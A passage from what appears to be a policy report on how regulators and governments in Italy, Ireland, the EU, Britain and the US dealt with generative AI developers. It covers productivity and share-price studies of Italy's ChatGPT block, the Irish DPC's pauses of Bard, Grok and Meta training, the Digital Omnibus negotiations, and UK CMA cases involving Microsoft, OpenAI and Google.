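Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their earlier paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a study of 36,358 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. It compares the first four working days of the block with the same four days a week earlier. The main measure is now whether a user recorded any of several kinds of output on a given day, such as submitting code or closing an "issue", GitHub's term for a reported fault or request. The 50% fall in the earlier paper no longer appears. The block had no significant effect on output overall, although Italians closed fewer issues.

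The average effect hid a difference by experience. Users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later became about 10% more likely to record output during the first two working days of the block, and project owners accepted more of their code. Longer-standing users produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues, which the study treats as routine work. The study's explanation is that the ChatGPT of early 2023 often produced faulty code and beginners were slow to notice. It cites a test in which ChatGPT answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. It also allows that ChatGPT may have been a distraction.

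Part of the improvement among Italian beginners may have been a return to normal after a poor week. During the block, their rate of accepted code rose by 1.2 percentage points relative to the other countries. When Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated the calculation for the week before the block, they found a drop of 0.6 points, a borderline result.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the block, four during it and four after. They matched Italians with French and Portuguese users with similar profiles, past activity and programming languages. They counted the projects each person started, the code changes they saved and the changes they proposed to others. Italians' total fell by 6.4% over the four weeks of the block, with a margin of error from about 2% to 10%. In the first week alone, it fell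 by 8.7%. The average Italian user recorded about six such actions a week, so a 6.4% fall means one fewer every two and a half weeks.

In this study, the newest quarter of users produced 15.2% less during the block and had not fully recovered four weeks after it ended, while the other groups showed no significant change. Italians also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, a borderline result.

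| Study | Programmers | Period of the block | Measure | Result in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | 8,193 in Italy, Austria and France | First 2 working days | Daily chance of publishing a release | Down about 50%, only among users who listed an organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | 36,358 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | First 4 working days | Daily chance of recording any output | No significant change |
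| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | First week | Number of coding actions a week | Down 8.7% |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | The same | All 4 weeks | The same | Down 6.4% |

### Why the estimates disagree

The 50% and 6.4% figures are compatible because they measure different things. Releases are infrequent, and a programmer can put one off for two days, so a short disruption can halve the number of releases while ordinary coding barely changes.

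The conflict between the two larger studies is harder to explain. Bonabi and colleagues attribute it to the length of the window, arguing that four days are too few to show how software work responds. That cannot be the whole answer, because their estimate is larger for the first week than for the month. The choice of baseline also explains little. Their first-week fall is 7.9% when measured against only the week before the block and 8.7% when measured against all eight earlier weeks.

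Other differences probably matter more. The 2024 paper leaves out weekends and Good Friday, while *Beyond Code* counts every day. The 2024 paper also records only whether a person did anything on a given day, so it would miss a drop from ten saved changes to three. Beginners still came out ahead when it counted actions instead, so the measure alone doesn't explain the conflict. The two papers also define "beginners" differently. *Beyond Code* would not place someone who opened an account in 2017, six years before the block, among the newest quarter of users.

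The estimates also depend on the statistical model. Kreitmeir and Raschky allowed Italy and the comparison countries to follow different trends. Without that adjustment, their data show a significant rise of about 5% in overall Italian output, over the same days for which *Beyond Code* finds a loss. Estimates this sensitive to the model are a poor basis for firm claims about a single week.

Circumvention pushes all the estimates towards zero, because an Italian with a VPN counts as blocked but can still use ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues tried to avoid this by looking only at the first week, when they assumed few people had a VPN. But VPN installations began to surge on the day of the block, so circumvention affects the first week more than they assumed.

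The studies also contradict each other on what else Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that two rival chatbots, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard, remained accessible. Bonabi and colleagues reply that neither had launched in Italy, and Bertomeu and colleagues likewise date Bard's European launch to July 2023. But Claude was available through Poe, a service that gives access to several companies' chatbots. In a post to an Italian mailing list on 3 April, Antonio (2023) recommended Poe in place of a VPN. The post shows that *Beyond Code* was wrong to rule out substitutes altogether, though it doesn't show how many people followed the advice.

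GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code, also kept working in Italy. Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in other languages. Output fell by 5.2% in the supported languages and by 8.5% in the others. They conclude that few Italians switched to Copilot, since the two figures are close. Switching would produce a gap in this direction, but the gap is small enough to be chance.

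*Beyond Code* gives the best estimate of how much the block reduced output over the whole month, because it covers the full period and shows that the countries' output had moved together for the eight weeks beforehand. Output was clearly lower in the first week, close to normal in the next two and lower again in the fourth, though that last result is borderline. The fourth week included Italy's Liberation Day, which fell on a Tuesday, and many Italians take the Monday off too. The study adjusts for public holidays but not for extra days of leave.

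### Share prices

Share prices offer a different kind of measure because they reflect the earnings investors expect. Bertomeu and colleagues matched 228 Italian listed companies with 228 companies of similar size, profitability and industry elsewhere in the EU and in Britain. They classed information businesses and professional, scientific and technical services as highly exposed to generative AI, because earlier research found that ChatGPT could do or speed up many of the tasks in those industries. They left out banks and insurers because of the turmoil in European banking that spring.

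The paper's calculation adds a third comparison to difference-in-differences. During the block, exposed companies in the matched group did 4.7% better than others in that group, while exposed Italian companies did about 4% worse than other Italian companies. The gap is 8.7%, which the paper rounds to 9%. More than half of the estimated loss is therefore a gain that exposed companies made abroad and Italian ones missed. Other ways of measuring exposure gave losses between 6.8% and 9.2%. The result also held when the comparison group contained only British companies, whose investors had less reason to fear a block of their own. Smaller and younger Italian companies did about 7% worse than larger and older ones.

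The Italian stock market as a whole did not react significantly to the block, but the study provides evidence that investors marked some companies down relative to others. Olin Business School's *A cautionary tale* (2023), an article from the university where one of the economists works, went further than the study supports by suggesting that the block might have provided the strongest evidence yet of ChatGPT's effect on business.

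Even that loss is too large to come from a month without ChatGPT. A company whose output fell by 6.4% for one month would lose about 0.5% of a year's output, and a share price reflects many years of profits. The price gap also did not close in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors had begun to worry about future regulation. If so, the 9% measures fear of what Italy might do next, and possibly other bad news for the same companies that month.

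The peer-reviewed version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), makes a safer comparison. It compares financial analysts based in Italy with foreign analysts covering the same Italian companies, so bad news about a company affects both groups. During the block the Italian analysts issued fewer forecasts, and their forecasts became less accurate. The gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares also widened, a sign that investors were less well informed. The abstract reports no loss in share prices.

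### Whether the cost gives a developer bargaining power

These studies observe users, investors and analysts. None has data on OpenAI's decisions, so they cannot explain why it complied. They also cannot isolate Salvini's influence, because the order, the block and his first criticism all came within four days, and a comparison with France or Portugal measures their combined effect. Exposed Italian companies' shares kept losing ground after he spoke, which weakly suggests that investors did not expect him to end the block quickly.

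The studies also came too late to affect the negotiations. The earliest is dated 20 April 2023, nine days after the Garante set its conditions. Any pressure on the regulator came from complaints and guesses about the block's cost.

A developer facing a similar order today could cite the results. The GDPR's preamble tells authorities to choose proportionate measures and avoid superfluous costs, so a credible estimate of lost output is relevant to a legal challenge. A minister sympathetic to the developer could also use it. But none of the studies tries to value the privacy that the order protected. A regulator could also answer that the best estimate is a modest loss in one occupation, and that studies of the same days disagree on whether beginners lost or gained.

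The block hurts the developer too, so how long each side can hold out matters more than the size of the national loss. Both can hold out longer when the block is easy to get around. Users with a VPN stop complaining to politicians, which eases the pressure on the regulator, and keep using the product, which limits the developer's losses. The order protects these users least, because they appear to the developer to be in another country and it goes on processing their data.

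A developer's bargaining power depends above all on whether users can replace its product. In April 2023 ChatGPT had few rivals in Italy, so blocking it came close to blocking chatbots altogether. When several similar products are available, blocking one has little effect on users but does its developer serious harm, because the customers who leave may not return. The developer would then have a strong position only if the regulator's objection, such as the lack of a legal basis for training, applied equally to its rivals and threatened to remove them all.

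## Case reports on products paused through Ireland, and the EU dispute over training data

Italy could act alone against OpenAI because the company had no office in the EU. Google, Meta and X run their European businesses from Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is their lead authority and its decisions apply across the EEA. In 2023 and 2024, each of the three delayed or stopped a generative AI project after the DPC objected. The DPC took X to court but never issued a ban.

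Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) does most of this work through what it calls supervision. A company describes a planned product before launch, and DPC staff review its risk assessments and recommend changes. The process is voluntary and separate from the DPC's formal inquiries, which can end in fines. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) calls this process a "quasi-regulatory sandbox". Supervision covered about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, according to Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. A company can reject a recommendation, but the DPC can then open an inquiry or apply to a court. The DPC's award application, *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025* (2025), lists recommended pauses and court orders as parts of the same approach.

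### Google's Bard, 2023

Google opened its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023. In May it extended the service to about 180 countries and territories but left out the EU. It then told the DPC that it would launch there in mid-June. The DPC objected that it had not received a detailed briefing or seen an impact assessment.

Google released Bard in the EU on 13 July, about four weeks later than planned. By then it had explained more clearly how it used people's data and given users more control over it. It also promised the DPC a report after three months of operation. In a 2024 Reuters interview carried by Echo Live as *Tech giants working closely on AI compliance, says Data Protection Commission*, DPC commissioner Dale Sunderland confirmed that Google had agreed to delay and change the chatbot after consulting the DPC.

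Europeans waited about 16 weeks longer than Americans for Bard, but the DPC's objection explains only the last four weeks. Google chose to wait the first twelve, perhaps because Italy had acted against ChatGPT ten days after Bard's American launch. The DPC's concerns were mostly about documents, notices and settings, which a company can fix in a month. Resolving them did not settle whether Google had trained its models lawfully. In September 2024 the DPC opened an inquiry into whether Google had properly assessed the risks before training PaLM 2, a model that had powered Bard.

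### X's Grok, 2024

On 7 May 2024 X, formerly Twitter, began using its European users' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In August, after long talks with X, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) applied to the Irish High Court under section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which lets it seek an order to suspend, restrict or prohibit processing when people's rights need urgent protection. It was the first lead authority to take such a step, according to its statement *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024).

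Euronews' *X suspends data processing for AI model after legal complaint* (2024) dates the filing to Tuesday 6 August. Ms Justice Reynolds heard the application two days later and accepted that it was urgent. She said that X seemed to agree that certain safeguards were necessary, but that it had introduced them only some months after training began and had not given them to all users at once.

X had publicly called the requested order unwarranted and overbroad, but at the hearing it undertook to stop using the disputed posts. The Data Protection Commission (2024) announced that X made the undertaking permanent on 4 September and that the court struck out the case. X therefore avoided a ruling on whether the training had been lawful. Other authorities could have cited such a ruling against X and its competitors.

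Accounts of what X promised differ. The Irish Times' *X stopped using EU user data to train its AI tool* (2024) described an undertaking not to train any of X's AI systems on Europeans' data, while the Data Protection Commission (DPC) mentioned only posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024. The DPC's version fits later events better, because in April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' public posts to train the Grok models (Data Protection Commission, 2025), which would be odd if X had given up all such training. The DPC's announcements of the settlement also mention no duty to delete or retrain a model already trained on the posts.

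The training inquiry was still open when the DPC reported on its 2025 work, according to *The Data Protection Commission’s 2025 Annual Report*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox. In February, the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced a separate inquiry into sexualised images of real people, including children, that users apparently made with Grok.

### Meta's pause

In March 2024 Meta told the DPC that it planned to train its large language model on content that adults had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram in the EEA. It relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis and offered users an objection form. The change was due on 26 June. Early that month noyb, a Vienna privacy organisation founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints with 11 data protection authorities. The DPC had also identified problems with the plan, and Meta paused it on 14 June.

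The Data Protection Commission (DPC) has described the pause in two ways. Its *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) says that Meta "informed" the regulator of its plans to pause, while its *Annual Report 2025* says that Meta agreed to the DPC's request, which was not a legal order. Meta's reaction in June 2024 supports the annual report, because the company said it was disappointed by the request and called it a step backwards for European innovation.

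More than 11 months passed before Meta resumed training. For part of that time it was waiting for the EDPB, because the DPC had decided to seek a common European position before judging individual companies.

### The EDPB's opinion on AI models

The DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion on 4 September 2024, the day the X case ended. It hoped the opinion would also help it deal with complaints about several other developers. The EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 that December. Such opinions do not decide individual cases, but if an authority does not follow one, the EDPB can settle the matter with a binding decision.

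One question was when a model counts as anonymous. The GDPR does not cover anonymous information, so a company could run or share an anonymous model without a legal basis for the data behind it. Hamburg's data protection authority had argued in July 2024 that large language models store no personal data at all, because they contain only numerical relationships between fragments of words. The EDPB rejected any general rule and told authorities to examine each model. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if both of these are very unlikely:

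- someone extracts personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model;
- a user obtains such data through prompts, whether or not the user meant to.

The assessment has to cover every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model fails the test if a person's home address appeared in its training data and it reliably gives that address when a user asks. If the model invents a wrong address, the developer may have breached the GDPR's accuracy rule, but the user has not extracted any training data.

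Developers have to prove anonymity with records of how they chose and filtered sources, how they limited the influence of any one person's data during training, and how the model withstood attacks such as membership inference, which attempts to determine whether a particular person's data was in the training set. Without adequate records, an authority may conclude that the developer has not met its duty to show compliance.

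The EDPB also explained how a developer can rely on legitimate interests:

1. The developer must have a lawful interest that it can state precisely and that is real, not speculative. Building a chatbot to assist users can qualify.
2. The processing must be necessary. If the developer could reach the same goal with less personal data, or none, it fails here.
3. People's rights must not outweigh the interest. The authority considers what people could reasonably expect, which depends on where they posted the data, their relationship with the company and what it told them. That a post is public does not settle the matter.

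A developer can improve its position at the third step with safeguards such as removing names, leaving out sensitive websites, or letting people object without giving a reason. These count only if they go beyond what the GDPR requires.

Under the opinion, if a developer trained a model unlawfully and personal data remains in it, the authority must judge whether that breach also makes the developer's later use of the model unlawful. If a different company deploys the model, it should have checked how the developer built it, and more thoroughly when the deployment carries greater risks. If the developer made the model truly anonymous before use, the GDPR does not apply to running it, but it still applies to the handling of personal data in users' prompts. For the unlawful training itself, an authority can fine the developer or order it to erase the unlawfully used data or, in serious cases,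 the whole dataset or the model.

The opinion therefore favoured developers on the legal basis, because they do not need consent if they pass the three steps. It was stricter on anonymity and consequences. It set no numerical threshold for "very unlikely" and did not address the GDPR's rules on sensitive data, such as health or religion. Those rules were the main legal difficulty for a company training on hundreds of millions of social media posts.

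### Meta's return, and the attempts to stop it in Germany

Meta sent the DPC new documents in February 2025 and planned to begin training on 27 May. After comments from the other European authorities, the DPC recommended changes, and Meta adopted several:

- it notified users again and gave them more time to respond;
- it simplified the objection form and made it work inside the apps in every European country;
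- it explained how users could make their public posts private to keep them out of training;
- it removed identifying details from the data and added filters to the training set and to the model's output.

The Cross-Border Data Forum overstated the change when it concluded that these conditions "bore little resemblance" to Meta's original proposal. Meta still trained on adults' public posts, relied on legitimate interests and left it to users to object. The DPC improved people's chances of learning about the training and opting out, and reduced the risk that the model would reveal their details.

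The DPC did not approve the plan, and it stressed in its annual report that it had not found Meta's training compliant. It also required Meta to report on how well the safeguards worked. In May 2025 the DPC expected that evaluation in October, but by the time of the annual report, Meta was due to submit it only after completing a training run on European data.

Two German bodies tried to stop Meta's training in the weeks before it began. The consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, opened an urgency procedure to bar the company from using the data of people in Germany, much as his authority had done with Facebook in 2021.

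The Cologne court rejected the application on 23 May 2025 (case 15 UKl 2/25). After a summary examination, it found that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. The court saw no less intrusive way for Meta to reach its goal as effectively, and gave weight to the removal of identifying details and to users' ability to object or make their posts private. It held that the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data applied to information about third parties only once the person concerned asked Meta to remove it. It also found no breach of the Digital Markets Act, which forbids the largest platforms from combining personal data from different services without consent. The court reasoned that putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set did not combine data about any particular user.

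On 27 May, the day training began, the Hamburg authority dropped its procedure. It said the European authorities would evaluate Meta's training together and that a measure for Germany alone was not the right way to settle their differences. A three-month ban in one country would also have been hard to enforce against a single model trained on posts from the whole EEA.

The Cologne judgment is final, but it came in emergency proceedings and does not bind other courts. Its reasoning on sensitive data is the weakest part because it relies on people asking Meta to remove posts about them, and people who do not know that such a post is in the training set will not ask.

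LinkedIn avoided a public pause by telling the DPC of its plans early. In March 2025 it announced that from November it would train its own models on members' data. After the DPC objected to several points, LinkedIn used less data from a shorter period, strengthened its measures to exclude members under 18 and filtered out some sensitive content, such as trade union pages. The DPC again declined to approve the training but saw no need for further action. OpenAI told the DPC in February 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, a tool that books tables or compares prices for a user. The company demonstrated the safeguards to DPC staff, rewrote its notices and launched the tool in the EU in July.

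### What the Irish government said

Neither the DPC's announcements about Bard, Meta and X nor the Reuters, Euronews and Irish Times reports mention opposition from Irish ministers, so on that evidence none of the three pauses was a clash between regulator and government. A minister may still have complained elsewhere, such as in parliament, but the DPC and the Irish government showed few signs of conflict. In May 2025, the month Meta resumed training, the prime minister, Micheál Martin, and the justice minister opened the DPC's new offices. The DPC's funding for 2025 was €29.12 million, about €1 million more than in 2024.

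There may have been no open conflict because Irish ministers respect the DPC's independence, or because the DPC already takes account of the government's wish to keep American technology companies in Dublin, as Weingast and Moran's argument about the FTC would predict. The case against X is evidence against the second explanation, since a deferential regulator is unlikely to have been the first in Europe to take a developer to court. The government could influence the DPC later through appointments. Niamh Sweeney, who became its third commissioner in October 2025, had worked in public policy for Facebook and WhatsApp, but she arrived after all three pauses had ended.

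The open disagreement with an executive branch was in Brussels. The DPC's dispute was with another regulator, the Hamburg authority, and the Cologne case was between a consumer group and a company.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The part that postpones deadlines in the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but the changes to the GDPR are still a bill. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS opposed some of the Commission's main ideas in Joint Opinion 2/2026. The table shows the three most disputed provisions and what became of them in the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate laws.

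| Subject | Commission's proposal | EDPB and EDPS | Council position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Data is not personal for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person | Opposed | Keeps the existing definition |
| Article 41a, on pseudonymised data (data with names replaced by codes) | The Commission decides when such data stops being personal | Asked for its deletion | Drops it and gives the EDPB a role in providing guidance |
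| Article 88c, on AI | Companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI | Accepted it if legislators added safeguards | Keeps it as Article 88bis |

The change to the definition of personal data could have affected training more than the article on AI. *The Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, explains that the GDPR would no longer apply to a company that could not reasonably identify the people in its data. For example, if a hospital replaced patients' names with codes, kept the key and sent the records to a developer, the developer could train on them without needing a legal basis, while the hospital would remain bound by the GDPR. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, warned that the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

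The dispute over Article 41a was also about power, because the article would have moved decisions about pseudonymised data from the regulators to the Commission. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which supported the article, argued that the EDPB and the EDPS wanted to delete it for this reason. Their self-interest doesn't make them wrong, since the Commission, like a national government, can have interests of its own.

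The two sides were closer on Article 88c than the public argument suggested. The EDPB had already accepted in Opinion 28/2024 that developers could rely on legitimate interests, so the Commission was largely writing the regulators' position into law. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* concluded that the article "clarifies, but it does not transform". It also pointed out that a right to object means little once a company has trained a model, because one person's contribution is hard to remove.

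### What developers asked for

Developers had complained about the regulators well before the Commission acted. In an open letter in September 2024, three months after Meta's pause, Meta, Spotify, Ericsson and other companies blamed data protection authorities for uncertainty about which data companies could use to train AI. They asked for quick, consistent decisions that would let them use European data. When the Commission published its bill, industry groups urged legislators to keep Article 88c as a single standard for the whole EU. EAIF (2026), a European AI industry association, said the article clarified what companies could already do.

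The letter shows that the pause led to lobbying, but not that the lobbying produced the bill. The Commission also had its own reasons to act. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, which the Commission had requested, appeared in the same month as the letter and also criticised how national authorities applied the GDPR.

Article 88c would have helped Meta less in 2024 than the lobbying implies. The DPC's published list of Meta's changes covers notices, objection forms, filters and risk assessments, which a developer would still need under the article. It might have saved the months that the DPC spent waiting for the EDPB's opinion.

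### How the governments changed their minds

The national governments initially sided with the regulators. Their first draft removed the new definition of personal data and the Commission's powers over pseudonymised data. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed both changes in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026), Latvia objected that an exception for AI would break the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike. In April the governments rejected Article 88c altogether. Agence Europe (2026) pointed out that this went further than the EDPB and the EDPS had asked.

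The rejection lasted about five weeks, until a draft of 21 May again suggested that AI development could rely on legitimate interests (Tar and Newman, 2026). Cyprus held the presidency of the Council at the time, so Ireland did not begin the reversal. Critics later focused on Ireland, which took over the presidency in July and drafted the text that the governments adopted. In September Max Schrems warned of a data "land grab" in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026).

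The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Two Irish ministers, Thomas Byrne and Helen McEntee, welcomed it as a way to cut costs for business. They did not criticise the DPC, although their government was helping to change the law it enforces.

Commentators disagree about what Article 88bis would permit. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, read it as confirming in law that companies can train and run AI on personal data without consent, a practice already common but legally contested. Schrems called the provision "digital expropriation", and noyb's *AI* (2026) argued that it would automatically put the interests of AI companies above people's rights, even for people who had never been their customers and for messages written decades ago.

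Whether noyb is right depends on the third step of the legitimate interests test, which weighs a company's interest against people's rights. The article changes little if authorities still do this weighing for each company, but if it settles the balance in advance, they lose their main ground for objecting to a particular training plan. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that the legal basis would remain Article 6 of the GDPR, including the right to object, which suggests that the weighing would survive. noyb's criticism of the safeguards is stronger. It noted that the Council had only referred to duties that already apply to all processing, and under the EDPB's opinion such duties add nothing to a company's side of the balance. The Commission's original draft had offered more, with an unconditional right to object.

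The bill also contains an exception for sensitive data. According to a Council of the EU paper, the Council's presidency had suggested limiting this exception to data that turns up incidentally and remains despite a company's efforts to remove it. The limited exception would cover a remark about someone's illness in a scraped forum, but not a dataset of medical records that a developer collected on purpose.

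noyb and Rudl contradict each other on Germany. noyb wrote that the Council had approved the text with German support, while Rudl reported that Germany voted against it with Austria and Estonia. The German objections that Rudl described concerned rules on cookies and the lack of an impact study, so Germany may have accepted the AI article and rejected the package. If so, the vote is not evidence of German support for the regulators.

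None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to agree on its position in February 2027, and will then negotiate with the governments and the Commission. In October 2026 the camps in Parliament still disagreed widely, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Until all three institutions agree, the DPC applies the existing GDPR.

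The Commission's proposal came too late to affect how developers responded to the earlier pauses. Google launched Bard in 2023, X settled in 2024, and Meta resumed training six months before the proposal was published.

### Private messages, November and December 2026

By late 2026 developers wanted to train on a new kind of data, collected by AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for their users. Many agents can connect to a user's email and messaging accounts. An agent that reads a user's inbox also reads messages from other people, who have not agreed to this and probably don't know about it.

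In November the DPC asked X to stop training its models on information about other people that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. X confirmed it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), relaying a Politico report. Unlike in 2024, the DPC did not need to go to court.

On 4 December the DPC announced that it had obtained wider commitments. Several companies that had planned to train models on private messages accessible to their agents or similar tools had agreed not to (Data Protection Commission, *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, 2026). The DPC called such training a serious intrusion for both users and non-users and said it did not comply with the GDPR. This was a much firmer position than the DPC had taken on Meta's and LinkedIn's training on public posts, which it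 had neither approved nor condemned. Several companies also promised not to train on sensitive data such as health records, though talks about this continue.

The DPC did not name any companies, so it is unclear whether X's suspension is one of these commitments. It did not publish the wording of the commitments or an end date, and it has promised to take further action if necessary.

The companies gave up the training six weeks after the EU's governments had backed a more permissive rule, which might eventually allow it if noyb's reading of Article 88bis is correct. A developer confident of the new law could have refused and argued that the DPC was enforcing a rule about to disappear, but none is known to have done so. The commitments show that developers still obey the regulator while the bill is pending. They may not have abandoned training on private messages for good, because a company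 loses little by giving up the plan now if it can revive it once the law changes.

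## Case reports from the United Kingdom and the United States

Governments can sometimes get a regulator to change course without new legislation. In 2025 British ministers replaced the chair of their competition authority, California's governor wrote to his state's privacy agency to oppose its draft rules, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cancelled an order it had issued under the previous administration. In June 2026 the US government took the stricter side, when a Commerce Department order led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to switch off its two newest models worldwide. Security experts objected, and members of Congress demanded an explanation.

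### Britain replaces its competition chair

Marcus Bokkerink had chaired the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) since September 2022. On 21 January 2025 the UK government announced that he was stepping down and that Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British and Chinese businesses, would become interim chair. The government's press release, *Former Amazon boss named interim chair of CMA* (2025), linked the appointment to a meeting at which ministers had told regulators to remove barriers to business. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, called for "pro-business decisions that will drive prosperity and growth".

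Officially, Bokkerink resigned, but Retail Week reported that ministers had ousted him because they did not believe the CMA was focused enough on growth. That week the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, told an audience in Davos that Bokkerink had a "different strategic approach" from the government's, according to Alliance News' *UK CMA boss stepped down over "different approach", says chancellor* (2025). In a parting statement, he warned against competition authorities becoming "vulnerable to short-term expediency or vested ...".

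Ministers also sent the CMA a new statement of the government's priorities. The UK government's *Strategic steer to the Competition and Markets Authority* (2025), published on 15 May, began by naming economic growth as the government's primary mission. Some respondents to the draft had asked ministers to confirm the CMA's independence. Ministers replied in the UK government's *Consultation outcome* that independence was already implicit, and added a reminder that the CMA must exercise its functions "properly and independently". The same passage still told the CMA to use its powers with growth and investment in mind.

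Gurr became permanent chair on 27 February 2026 for a five-year term. A parliamentary committee had approved him, but with reservations about both the appointment and the CMA's recent approach to enforcement, according to the law firm Macfarlanes' commentary *Confirmation of CMA permanent Chair highlights the political tightrope* (2026).

This episode is not a clash as defined here, because ministers objected to the CMA's general approach rather than to a position it had taken on generative AI. It is still useful because the CMA was working on generative AI cases both before and after its chair changed. If the government's pressure reached developers through the regulator, those cases should show it.

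### Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA began examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI on 8 December 2023, three weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and reinstated him within four days. The CMA suspected that Microsoft had helped bring him back, and so might have gained more control over OpenAI.

British merger law distinguishes three levels of control: material influence over another company's policy, control of that policy in practice, and full legal control. The CMA can review a move from one level to the next. Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence since its first investment in 2019, so the CMA had to decide whether Microsoft had since gained control in practice.

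On 5 March 2025, 43 days after Bokkerink's replacement, the CMA decided that it had not, and closed the case. It had formally launched a merger inquiry only the day before, according to the timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). The timing might suggest that a more business-friendly CMA had dropped an awkward case against a large American investor.

The CMA concluded that it had no power to review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, but added that it had not found the partnership free of competition concerns. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc*, the summary of its decision, relied particularly on changes that made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft. Microsoft had been OpenAI's only supplier of computing power. In January 2025 the two companies changed the contract so that, for most new capacity, Microsoft kept only the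 right to match a rival supplier's offer (a right of first refusal). Microsoft also let OpenAI build data centers with other partners, including the Stargate project, which started with an investment of $100 billion.

*Open and shut*, a commentary by the law firm Macfarlanes, draws on the full decision to partly explain why a question about jurisdiction took 15 months. CMA staff had read large volumes of the companies' internal documents while the partnership kept changing. This makes a sudden political instruction in early 2025 less likely, but the CMA may still have become more willing to accept the companies' account.

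Microsoft and OpenAI changed their contract but did not change any products. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to do so, since it wanted more computing power than one supplier had been providing. The inquiry may have made the change more attractive to Microsoft. Whether or not it did, the new terms gave the CMA a legal reason to close the inquiry, so the companies did not simply wait for the government to end it.

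### AI answers in Google Search

The CMA's work on Google Search took place almost entirely under Gurr. Google shows AI Overviews, summaries written by a generative model, above many of its ordinary search results, and it also offers a chatbot-like AI Mode. Both draw on web pages that Google collects for its search engine. Publishers complained that users read the summaries and no longer visited their sites. Publishers could already use a control called Google-Extended to keep their pages out of the training of Google's Gemini models, but the settings that kept text out of AI Overviews also cut back their previews in ordinary results.

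The government's steer is easiest to see in the measures the CMA postponed. In its June 2025 plans for Google Search, the CMA (2025) listed some measures it would not pursue for now. It also cited the steer as a reason to watch the American litigation against Google before acting on default agreements and access to search data. In *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026), the CMA said it would wait 12 months before deciding whether to require fair payment terms for publishers, the measure that could cost Google most.

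The CMA still designated Google as having strategic market status in general search on 10 October 2025, which allows it to impose rules on the company's conduct. On 28 January 2026 it proposed that Google let publishers keep their pages out of its generative AI. Google replied the same day in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*, saying it was "exploring" a way for sites to opt out and warning against controls that would break Search or confuse people. By March, Google said it was developing an opt-out.

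The final rule came on 3 June 2026. Under it, publishers can withhold their pages from three uses:

- training models;
- fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model for a particular purpose;
- grounding, in which the system looks up a page when a user asks a question and uses it in the answer.

Google must not rank a site lower in its ordinary search results for opting out. It must also give publishers figures on how users engage with their pages in AI answers, and attribute those pages clearly.

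The table shows how the CMA dealt with the main disagreements in the consultation, according to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026).

| Issue | Position of publishers or Google | CMA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Publishers said Google could otherwise use it to get round an opt-out from grounding | Added to the rule |
| Opting out page by page | Google said this needed more engineering time | Kept, with nine months to comply instead of six |
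| Finer controls, such as separate ones for AI Overviews and AI Mode | Publishers wanted them for bargaining | Not required for now |
| Figures on the factual accuracy of AI answers | Google said these would give sensitive information to rivals | Dropped |
| A procedure for complaints about wrong attribution | Publishers wanted one | Not required, as too burdensome |
| An independent audit at the start | Publishers wanted one, Google opposed it | Not required, though the CMA can commission one later |
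| Retaliation against publishers in other countries | Publishers might fear Google would lower their ranking abroad | Added a ban |

Google won several of these points. But the CMA made the central obligation stronger than its own proposal by adding fine-tuning, which suggests that ministers had not persuaded it to leave developers alone.

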